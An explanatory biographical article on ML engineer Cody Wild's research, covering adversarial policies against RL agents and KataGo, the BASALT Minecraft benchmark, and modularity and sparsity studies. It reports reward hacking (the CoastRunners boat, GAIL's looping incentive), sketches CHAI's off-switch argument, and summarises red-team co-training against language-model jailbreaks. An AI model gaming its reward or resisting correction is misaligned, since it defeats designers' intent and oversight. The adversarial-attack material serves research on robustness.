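# Cody Wild: Research Engineering at CHAI and Writing on Machine Learning and AI Alignment

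## Wild's career and the ideas behind the research

Cody Wild is a machine learning engineer and technical writer who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2018 to 2021, and then at Google. At CHAI, Wild was a research engineer, someone who builds a research project's code, tools and experiments and often co-authors its papers. Wild's projects there included a study of adversarial policies (game-playing programs that learn to make one particular opponent fail) and BASALT, a competition to build programs that play Minecraft and do tasks that have no score. Around 2019 and 2020, Wild also wrote summaries for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nearly all of Wild's research papers are joint work, so the newsletter and Wild's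 essays are a better guide to Wild's own opinions.

### Agents, rewards and the alignment problem

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy improves by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula called the reward function scores its behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not that behaviour is what the designer intended. Formally, the goal is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

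In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained with RL to score highly learned to circle forever collecting power-ups worth bonus points, and so it never finished the race. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, use this example to show the gap between a reward function and what its designer wants. They argue that training treats the reward function as defining correct behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence of the designer's wishes and may be flawed or incomplete. They propose giving the agent more evidence, an approach they call learning from human feedback (LfHF). Feedback here means any information people give about what they want. One form is a comparison, in which a person says which of two attempts was better. Another is imitation learning, which trains a policy from recordings of people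 doing the task. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the person's next action.

CHAI has a broader version of the same diagnosis. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, founded the centre in 2016 to redirect AI research towards systems that people can still control as those systems approach or pass human ability. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which the machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers assume to be complete and correct. As an example of the harm, he cites social media feeds that maximise user engagement and, in his view, have pushed people towards extremes. In CHAI's alternative, the machine aims to help people bring about the future they prefer, but is explicitly uncertain what that future is and treats human behaviour as evidence of it. CHAI formalises this as an assistance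 game, in which a person and a machine act together to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows at the start.

In this scheme, a robot has reason to let its owner switch it off because it is uncertain whether its actions will benefit the owner. Suppose it is considering an action that it believes has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner stop it, the owner blocks the harmful case and the expected value rises to 0.6, so the robot does best by letting the owner control the off switch. A robot that was certain of the +1 would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that the owner judges well, since an owner who often vetoed good actions would reduce the advantage. Russell therefore claims only that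 such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and says that the work of making the model practical is in its first phase.

Most of Wild's papers at CHAI are only loosely related to this theory. Russell lists the centre's findings on the fragility of RL systems, and its work on the internal structure of neural networks, under "other research outputs" that overlap with the concerns of the wider AI community. BASALT is closer to the theory because it tests how well an agent can learn a person's aim when no one has written it down as a formula.

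### Security research at Sophos

Wild came to CHAI from industry. According to the biography in CHAI's *Our People*, Wild earned a bachelor's degree in statistical economics from Tulane University and a master's in analytics from the University of San Francisco, then worked as a data scientist at LendUp, an online lender. Wild next joined Sophos Labs, part of the security company Sophos, on an applied research team developing deep learning models to detect viruses and other malicious files.

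Two papers came out of that job. The earlier one, *A Deep Learning Approach to Fast, Format-Agnostic Detection of Malicious Web Content* (Saxe, Harang and colleagues, 2018), describes a system for detecting web pages in which an attacker has hidden a short piece of hostile code among harmless material. A detector that looks only at the whole page can miss such a fragment, while running the page's code in an emulator takes time and exposes the emulator to attack. The system uses a simple pattern to split the page's text into short strings, divides the sequence into sixteen equal stretches and counts the strings in each. It then averages neighbouring stretches to represent eighths, quarters, halves and the whole page, giving 31 views. One network processes every view with the same weights. The system keeps the highest value of each of that network's 1,024 outputs across all the views, and a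 second network uses those values to classify the page.

The detector caught 97.5% of malicious pages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones, and it handled more than 100 pages a second on ordinary hardware. The team took its labels from about 60 commercial scanners, so the 97.5% figure might only show that the network had learned to copy existing products. To guard against this, they trained on pages first seen before a certain date, tested on pages from the following two months, and used the scanners' latest verdicts, which gave vendors time to catch up with new attacks. Saxe and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence that the model can catch attacks the vendors would at first miss, which seems a fair assessment.

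The other paper, *ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019), used the vendors' verdicts as extra training labels for a detector of malicious Windows program files. A standard detector learns from one label per file, malicious or benign. The *ALOHA* detector also learned to predict how many vendors had flagged the file, the individual verdicts of nine vendors, and tags for the type of malware. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors, with a weight of 1.0 on the main task and 0.1 on each of the others. Engineers could remove the extra outputs before using the detector. The team trained it on nine million files and tested it on about seven million. At one false alarm per thousand harmless files, it missed 42.6% fewer malicious files than a version trained only on the single label. At one false alarm per hundred thousand, it missed 53.8% fewer.

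Any additional task might help a network a little by discouraging it from memorising its training data, so Rudd and colleagues also ran experiments with synthetic targets. They concluded that the gain probably came from the information in the real targets. The paper appeared in March 2019 with Wild still listed at Sophos, although CHAI says Wild arrived in 2018. This is most likely due to the ordinary delay between doing research and publishing it.

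### The CHAI years

The organiser biography in the BASALT proposal is the most specific account of Wild's work at CHAI. It says Wild collaborated on "implementation, tooling, and experiment design" for two lines of research, adversarial attacks on RL policies and representation pretraining for imitation learning. In the latter, a network first learns to turn raw images into useful summaries, then learns to copy a demonstrator. These are a research engineer's contributions, and the biography does not credit Wild with originating the ideas. It also says Wild had by then published over 100,000 words of technical writing, including summaries of single papers and longer blog posts.

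The bibliography site csauthors.net has thirteen entries for Cody Wild's papers from 2018 to 2025. Two papers are listed twice, as a preprint and in conference proceedings, so the entries cover eleven separate works. ML Anthology also lists a 2022 workshop paper, bringing the total to twelve. Most of the twelve date from Wild's time at CHAI or report work done then.

Four of the papers examine whether a trained neural network divides into parts. Wild wrote these with Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Andrew Critch and Russell, and with Stephen Casper from the second paper on. If groups of neurons did separate jobs, an engineer could interpret a network by studying one group at a time. *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treated the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the size of each connection weight as the strength of the link between two points. The researchers divided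 the points into groups using a standard method called spectral clustering. They then calculated the normalised cut, which measures how much of each group's total link strength leads outside it, so a low value means tight clusters. To judge whether a network's value was low, they compared trained networks with others whose weights they had shuffled at random. Small image classifiers, after training and the removal of their weakest connections, were often more clustered than the shuffled versions, and more so when training had included dropout, the practice of randomly disabling neurons. Because tightly connected neurons don't necessarily share a function, *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested the clusters themselves, for instance by disabling one and observing the damage. It found that many clusters mattered more or responded more coherently than random groups of neurons.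 *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, from the same year, added ways of training a network to be more clustered with little loss of accuracy.

### Google: sparse layers and two ways of learning

CHAI lists Wild's later job as research software engineer at Google. Wild's affiliation is Google Research on the 2024 paper and Google DeepMind on the 2025 paper. Both papers are about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of hidden units that holds much of the model's capacity. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) examines models in which a function called ReLU sets every negative value in this block to zero, so most units are inactive for any one token.

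Earlier researchers had counted the units at zero for each token. Wild and Anderson also counted the units that stayed at zero across a whole batch of 8,192 tokens. Their main model had six layers with 32,768 hidden units in each. At the end of training, the first layer used 4.1% of its units on an average token and the last layer 3.0%, but over the batch the first layer used only 13.3% of its units and the last layer 95.6%. The first layer reused a small set of units, while the last used nearly all of its units, each one rarely. The figures depend on the training settings. At a third of the standard learning rate, the first layer's share over the batch rose to 37.4%.

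Engineers call a unit that never activates "dead". In this model, very few units stopped activating in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and a great many stopped soon afterwards. This timing fits badly with the usual explanation, that an unlucky batch disables a unit by accident, because such accidents should have been most common when the learning rate was highest. Wild and Anderson then took the units that were inactive at step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of the total, and forced them to stay at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not measurably change, whereas setting the same share of units to zero at random ruined the model.

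To test whether the network had been too wide, they trained a second model in which each layer had only as many units as the first model had ended up using. The new first layer used 18.2% of its 7,455 units, about the same fraction as before, and the model as a whole performed substantially worse. The share of units in use is therefore a poor measure of how many a layer needs.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025), on which Wild is fourth of ten authors, compares two ways of giving a language model new facts. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, and the other is in-context learning, which puts the facts in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A model fine-tuned on the statement that B's mother is A may fail to answer who A's child is, a known weakness called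 the "reversal curse." The researchers asked whether the same model does better when it reads the same material in its prompt.

For a fair test, the facts had to be new to the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the team invented most of them. One dataset held a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten training examples. Another had 69 syllogisms. For the largest, the team took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. The team also borrowed 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities from the original reversal-curse study, and fine-tuning and prompting differed most on these. If the fine-tuned model had seen a celebrity's name only before the description, it could almost never name the celebrity from the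 description, because it always chose names that had been answers in its training. When the model was given the whole dataset in its prompt instead, it was right nearly every time.

The gaps were smaller in the other tests. When the reversed fact belonged to the large hierarchy, fine-tuning alone did better than chance, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Neither method did well when training had included only a category's parent and no other fact about it. Nonsense words may also have lowered in-context accuracy, which fell considerably when the team replaced the celebrities' names with invented words.

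Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model read the training material in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The added text stated only what the original data already implied. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and in many cases beat it on the hierarchy. All the main results come from a single 2024 model. A smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning, though the enlarged training set still helped it.

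## Adversarial policies in deep reinforcement learning

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and Wild also wrote explainers about them. By 2017, researchers had shown that altered images could mislead RL agents too. This kind of attack requires control over the data the agent receives, which real-world attackers seldom have. A pedestrian, for example, can step into the road but cannot add noise to chosen pixels in a car's camera image. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an attacker could do similar damage just by behaving in a certain way where the victim can observe it.

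They found that it could. Wild, the project's research engineer, was the third of six authors on the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. A strong player beats many opponents because it plays the game well, whereas an adversarial policy may defeat the one victim it trained against even if it plays so badly that a beginner would beat it.

### Treating the victim as part of the environment

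Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a two-player Markov game. At each step, in state s, the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and each player has a reward function. Such games are hard to learn because each player's best action depends on what the other does, and the other may be learning too.

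The researchers remove this difficulty by assuming that the victim's policy, πᵥ, never changes. The attacker then faces a new transition function and a new reward function, with the victim's behaviour built into both:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b) and R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′), where b is a random draw from πᵥ(· | s).

Only the attacker still has a choice to make, so the game becomes the kind of single-agent problem that ordinary RL solves. The attacker cannot calculate T′ because it has no access to the victim's weights, but it can play against the victim many times and learn from the results.

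The researchers kept the victim's policy fixed because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. They also used only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative activity such as driving, an uncooperative partner can make even the best possible policy do badly, so a successful attack would reveal little about the victim.

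### The robot games

The experiments used four games between simulated robots, which another team had released in 2018 along with trained players. Kick and Defend is a football penalty. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two-legged robots, and Sumo Ants is the same match between four-legged ones. The victims had trained by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The attacker's only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

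In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker trained by self-play.

To test whether the adversary's visible posture was responsible, the researchers made a "masked" copy of the runner that always received a fixed, typical starting position instead of the opponent's real position. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The four players therefore form a cycle: the adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. No ranking by skill can describe these results. They also conflict with a theorem that extra information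 never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected result.

The adversary in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and beat most victims, but the Sumo results were mixed. A Sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. The Sumo win rates are not comparable with results under the original rules, which gave a draw when a player fell before its opponent had touched it. The researchers counted this as a loss so that an attack could succeed without contact.

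In Sumo Ants the adversary did much worse. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the victim observes 15 numbers for an ant's joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, so an ant has fewer ways to confuse it. The result is weak evidence for their explanation, because the experiment changed the robot's body as well as the number of observed dimensions, and a four-legged robot is harder to topple.

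### Was the result surprising?

Strangeness alone does not explain the adversary's success in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The victims had only met opponents that played properly, so the researchers tested whether any strange opponent would confuse them, using one that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for Kick and Defend, where these two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

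Measurements inside the victim's network support this. The team recorded the network's activations, the outputs of its internal units, while the victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. Under that model, the victim's activations were least likely when it played the adversary. They were almost as unlikely against the random opponent, which hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations alone are not enough to make the victim lose.

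Gleave and colleagues argue that self-play was supposed to make these victims robust, so it was not obvious that a policy trained against a fixed victim would learn to beat it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy. Researchers already knew that self-play with neural networks might not reach an equilibrium, but it had produced programs that beat human champions, so the gap could have been unimportant in practice. Some winning strategy had to exist against an imperfect victim, but this did not imply that an adversary would find one with so little training, or that it would win by lying on the floor.

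The obvious defence is to train the victim further against its adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against normal blockers. One retrained against both kinds of opponent kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker beat it about ten percentage points more often than before. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, now by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this change of tactic somewhat encouraging, because retraining seemed to have stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the victim, and they suggested retraining on a larger scale.

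### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so more skilled agents might not have shared their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. Four of the robot paper's six authors worked on this study, but Wild did not.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before a move. The attackers trained a similar program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the adversary's own moves as training data so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.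 This attack requires more access than the robot attack, because the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position.

The first adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early, while those stones still cancelled KataGo's points there under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

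A new attack on the patched program exposed a more fundamental weakness. The "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

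Human amateurs beat both adversaries, so the cycle found in the robot games exists at superhuman level too. This is evidence against an earlier argument that in games such as Go, stronger players beat weaker ones more reliably as skill rises. People can also learn the cyclic attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

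### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained in a 2023 discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, that such positions had probably been too rare for the network to learn a general method. The new games soon made the original adversary almost harmless at low search settings. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

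*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had run for much longer by the end of 2023. A new cyclic adversary beat the end-of-2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account of the work, noted that this rule almost never affects the right move and that the same shape is usually harmless in real games. Training therefore did little to teach the network the exception.

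The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary to beat the current victim, then trained the victim to resist it. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. With a modest amount of search, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Yet the ninth adversary won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the computing power spent on that victim. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's computing power and no access to the earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made it considerably harder to attack a program that searches deeply.

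For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods first, which might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached top human level with enough search, but a cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and named self-play as a likely candidate, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its errors.

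A later result complicates that suspicion. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the attack's probability of success was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional network was thus vulnerable even though it was trained without self-play. A shortage of ring-shaped groups in the training data would explain the weakness in networks trained either way. The improvement from mixing the layers was shown only against a fixed attack, a kind that earlier defences had already handled well. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play at nearly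 the same speed but no tests against cyclic attacks.

Wu also points to data in his own explanation, given in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones survives if it encloses two secure empty points, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether an eye is secure by counting how many of the four diagonal points the opponent holds, but this rule fails when the group loops back on itself. A person can learn this exception from a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

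In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think one way to make a program robust is to find more varied attacks with less computing power, so that the victim can train against many more of them. They also recommend trying training methods other than plain self-play.

### Newer attacks and defences

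Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tests one of those two ideas. On the attacking side, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) keeps the victim fixed but replaces the simple reward for winning with reward functions written by a language model. The system briefly trains an attacker on each of several candidates, then a second language model picks the best and passes the results back for another round. In Sumo, for example, the attacker might earn extra reward for unbalancing its opponent. The method also looks for critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most harm, and concentrates the attacker's training there. It achieved higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies in several environments.

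Other researchers have studied attacks outside two-player contests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses agents with no direct part in the victim's task to disrupt the victim's performance. An existing defence called PATROL could stop the attack in a zero-sum game between one attacker and one victim, provided the defender knew about the attacker in advance. It failed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

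Gleave and colleagues had avoided a difficulty that arises in cooperative tasks. An adversary whose only objective is to lower the victim's score can succeed by not doing its share of the work, and the victim learns nothing useful from the failure. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and proposes a training method that requires adversaries to keep acting in their own interest within the game, so that an adversary has to find a real flaw in the victim's policy.

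The main alternative to plain self-play is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods, League training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), using the robot paper's procedure of freezing the trained policy and training a PPO attacker against it. Policies from almost all the two-player methods were harder to exploit than a policy that had trained alone. The attacker still learned to beat every one more than half the time, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium. Adding opponents may be an inefficient way to close this gap, since population methods need more computing power and bring diminishing returns as the population grows, according to *DiffFP* (2025).

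Researchers now also train attackers and defenders together for language models, where the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker has to discover stronger attacks as the defenders become more robust, and that training it against many defenders at once keeps it from settling on a narrow class of attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested models trained this way against attackers that adapt to them. For one model, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for an attack that writes readable prompts, and from 61.6% to 25.3% for another attack, GCG. These reductions are large, but the remaining success rates still matter because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

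The same pattern appears when AI coding agents attack and defend. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents revised attacks on a simulated car and a walking robot over eight generations, while another agent revised the defences. Some defences worked, but some attacks kept succeeding. In the walking-robot experiment, the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself by the fifth and sixth generations. Each experiment ran only once, so the results cannot show whether a longer contest would eventually favour the defender.

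## The MineRL BASALT benchmark and learning without a reward function

The simulated wrestlers and the Go programs trained towards goals that the rules of a game define exactly. Many tasks have no exact definition of success, such as making a scenic waterfall or building a house that suits the village around it. BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, consists of tasks like these in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. It began as a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) lists Wild among the seven CHAI members involved. Wild was the second author of the competition proposal and the third author of the retrospective.

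### How reward functions go wrong

The CoastRunners boat went in circles because the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead stayed in a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

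Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer intended. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the agent gains reward when some measure of progress rises and loses it when the measure falls. Driving in a circle then earns nothing overall. Designers can apply this remedy only if they can measure progress. OpenAI also suggested demonstrations and human ratings, which are both forms of LfHF.

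### Why ordinary benchmarks flatter these methods

Researchers often test an LfHF method on a standard RL task by hiding the reward function during training and then using it to score the result. This can make a method look better than it is, because the environment may reveal the goal. The clearest example involves generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the demonstrator rather than the agent. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), so it gets more reward by acting like the demonstrator.

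In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output D = 0.5, so the agent received a reward of log 2, about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. It still scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward teaches the agent to stay up, and the real score includes a bonus for every step survived. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the agent had learned from demonstrations, though it had received none.

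The same reward does harm when the task is to finish quickly. In a small example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the demonstrator goes from A to B and then to a goal, which ends the episode. The agent could instead go from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Going back earns almost nothing, because the demonstrator never did it, but each trip from A to B earns 0.69 and the last step earns 1.10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the detour earns about 2.44 in total and the direct route only 1.78. An agent rewarded for imitation would therefore have a reason to go in circles, much like the boat.

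In the BASALT proposal, Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem with Atari games, where a wrong move often ends the game. Agents that seek only novelty do well at these games without a reward, because losing returns them to a start they have already seen. The organisers chose Minecraft because its players pursue many goals, so an agent can learn little from staying alive about which goal a person has in mind.

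### The tasks and the scoring

For each of four tasks, the organisers gave participants a short description in English and no reward function:

- **FindCave:** find a naturally formed cave, starting from a plain.
- **MakeWaterfall:** create a waterfall in the mountains, then "photograph" it by throwing a snowball. The agent's view at that moment counts as the picture, and judges consider how attractive it is.
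- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house and lure in a pair of animals that could breed.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

Participants also received recordings of people doing each task, which captured the player's view and actions 20 times a second. The organisers supplied a behavioural cloning baseline trained on these recordings. Its policy πθ assigns a probability to each action a given an image x, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise the average of log πθ(a | x) over the actions people took. On the waterfall task, the baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make one. Shah and colleagues suggest this is probably because placing water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, even though the task depends on it.

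Teams could use almost any method, including a reward function of their own, as long as they didn't extract hidden information from the game. In *BASALT*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the organisers predicted that neither hand-written rewards nor hand-coded rules would be enough without an enormous effort. A commenter replied that rules might work on these simple tasks but fail on harder ones.

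To score the agents, a person watched videos of two of them attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system treated each judgement as a match result and estimated each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The organisers then converted each agent's rating x on a task to (x − μ)/max(σ, 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, and averaged each agent's results across the four tasks.

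The proposal had called for dividing by σ alone. If all the agents behaved alike on some task, however, σ would be tiny, and dividing by it would make trivial differences large. A minimum divisor of 1 prevents this.

### The 2021 results

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the final scores, which include these:

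| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task. It scored 2.81 there and 2.67 in total, so its average over the other three tasks was about −0.05. On those three tasks, obsidian averaged 0.74, NotYourRL 0.69 and mina 0.30, so KAIROS would have come fourth without the waterfall task.

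The minimum divisor also changed which team won. On the house task, the scores of the eleven entries, including the baseline, had a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Dividing every task's scores by their actual standard deviation, as the proposal had planned, would have put obsidian first with about 1.28 and KAIROS fourth with about 0.48. The organisers' change was still sensible, because the typical uncertainty in one agent's TrueSkill rating was about 0.7 and the differences in house scores were therefore mostly noise.

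KAIROS combined learned parts with hand-written ones. Its team labelled about 82,000 images to train a network that sorts the agent's view into twelve classes, such as caves, animals or water. A second component estimated the agent's position from its movements. A hand-written program used the network's output and the position estimate to decide when to switch between subtasks. The agent learned to navigate by imitating the demonstrations, but the team scripted most of the rest. In FindCave, for instance, the agent threw the snowball that ended the attempt whenever the network classified its view as a cave with high confidence.

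The obsidian team relied on imitation alone and used nearly the same method for every task. Their algorithm, IQ-Learn, learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The Q-function implies both a policy and a reward function, so the algorithm needs no separate discriminator. The team also gave the network a memory of earlier steps. This helped the agent swim, which requires repeating an action many times, and stay near a finished waterfall instead of wandering off.

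NotYourRL planned to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer, and use it to improve an agent that had learned from demonstrations. The team ran short of time and replaced human judgements with automatic rules. Under these rules, human clips always ranked above the agent's, the agent's above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The reward model may have learned to distinguish human clips from program-generated ones without learning much about the tasks, such as making a waterfall or an animal pen. The team submitted the agent trained by imitation, without the reward model.

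None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it when the organisers retrained an agent. The 2021 competition therefore tested learning from demonstrations much more than learning from comparisons or corrections. The organisers had bet against hand-coded rules, and the KAIROS result partly counts against that bet. But the team's scripts depended on a great deal of human labelling, and even the best entries found caves far less reliably than people do.

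BASALT attracted around 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, compared with about 450 and 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, a related Minecraft contest with a reward function. Only about five teams did more than modify the baseline. In the retrospective, Shah and colleagues suspect that an awkward submission system was part of the reason. They also note that without a reward function teams could hardly tell whether a change had helped, and that the public leaderboard had too few judgements to make up for this. Its ranking was completely different from the final one. FindCave, meant as the easy task, was hard enough to slow everyone down. No team made much progress on house building, which the organisers had designed to be the hardest task.

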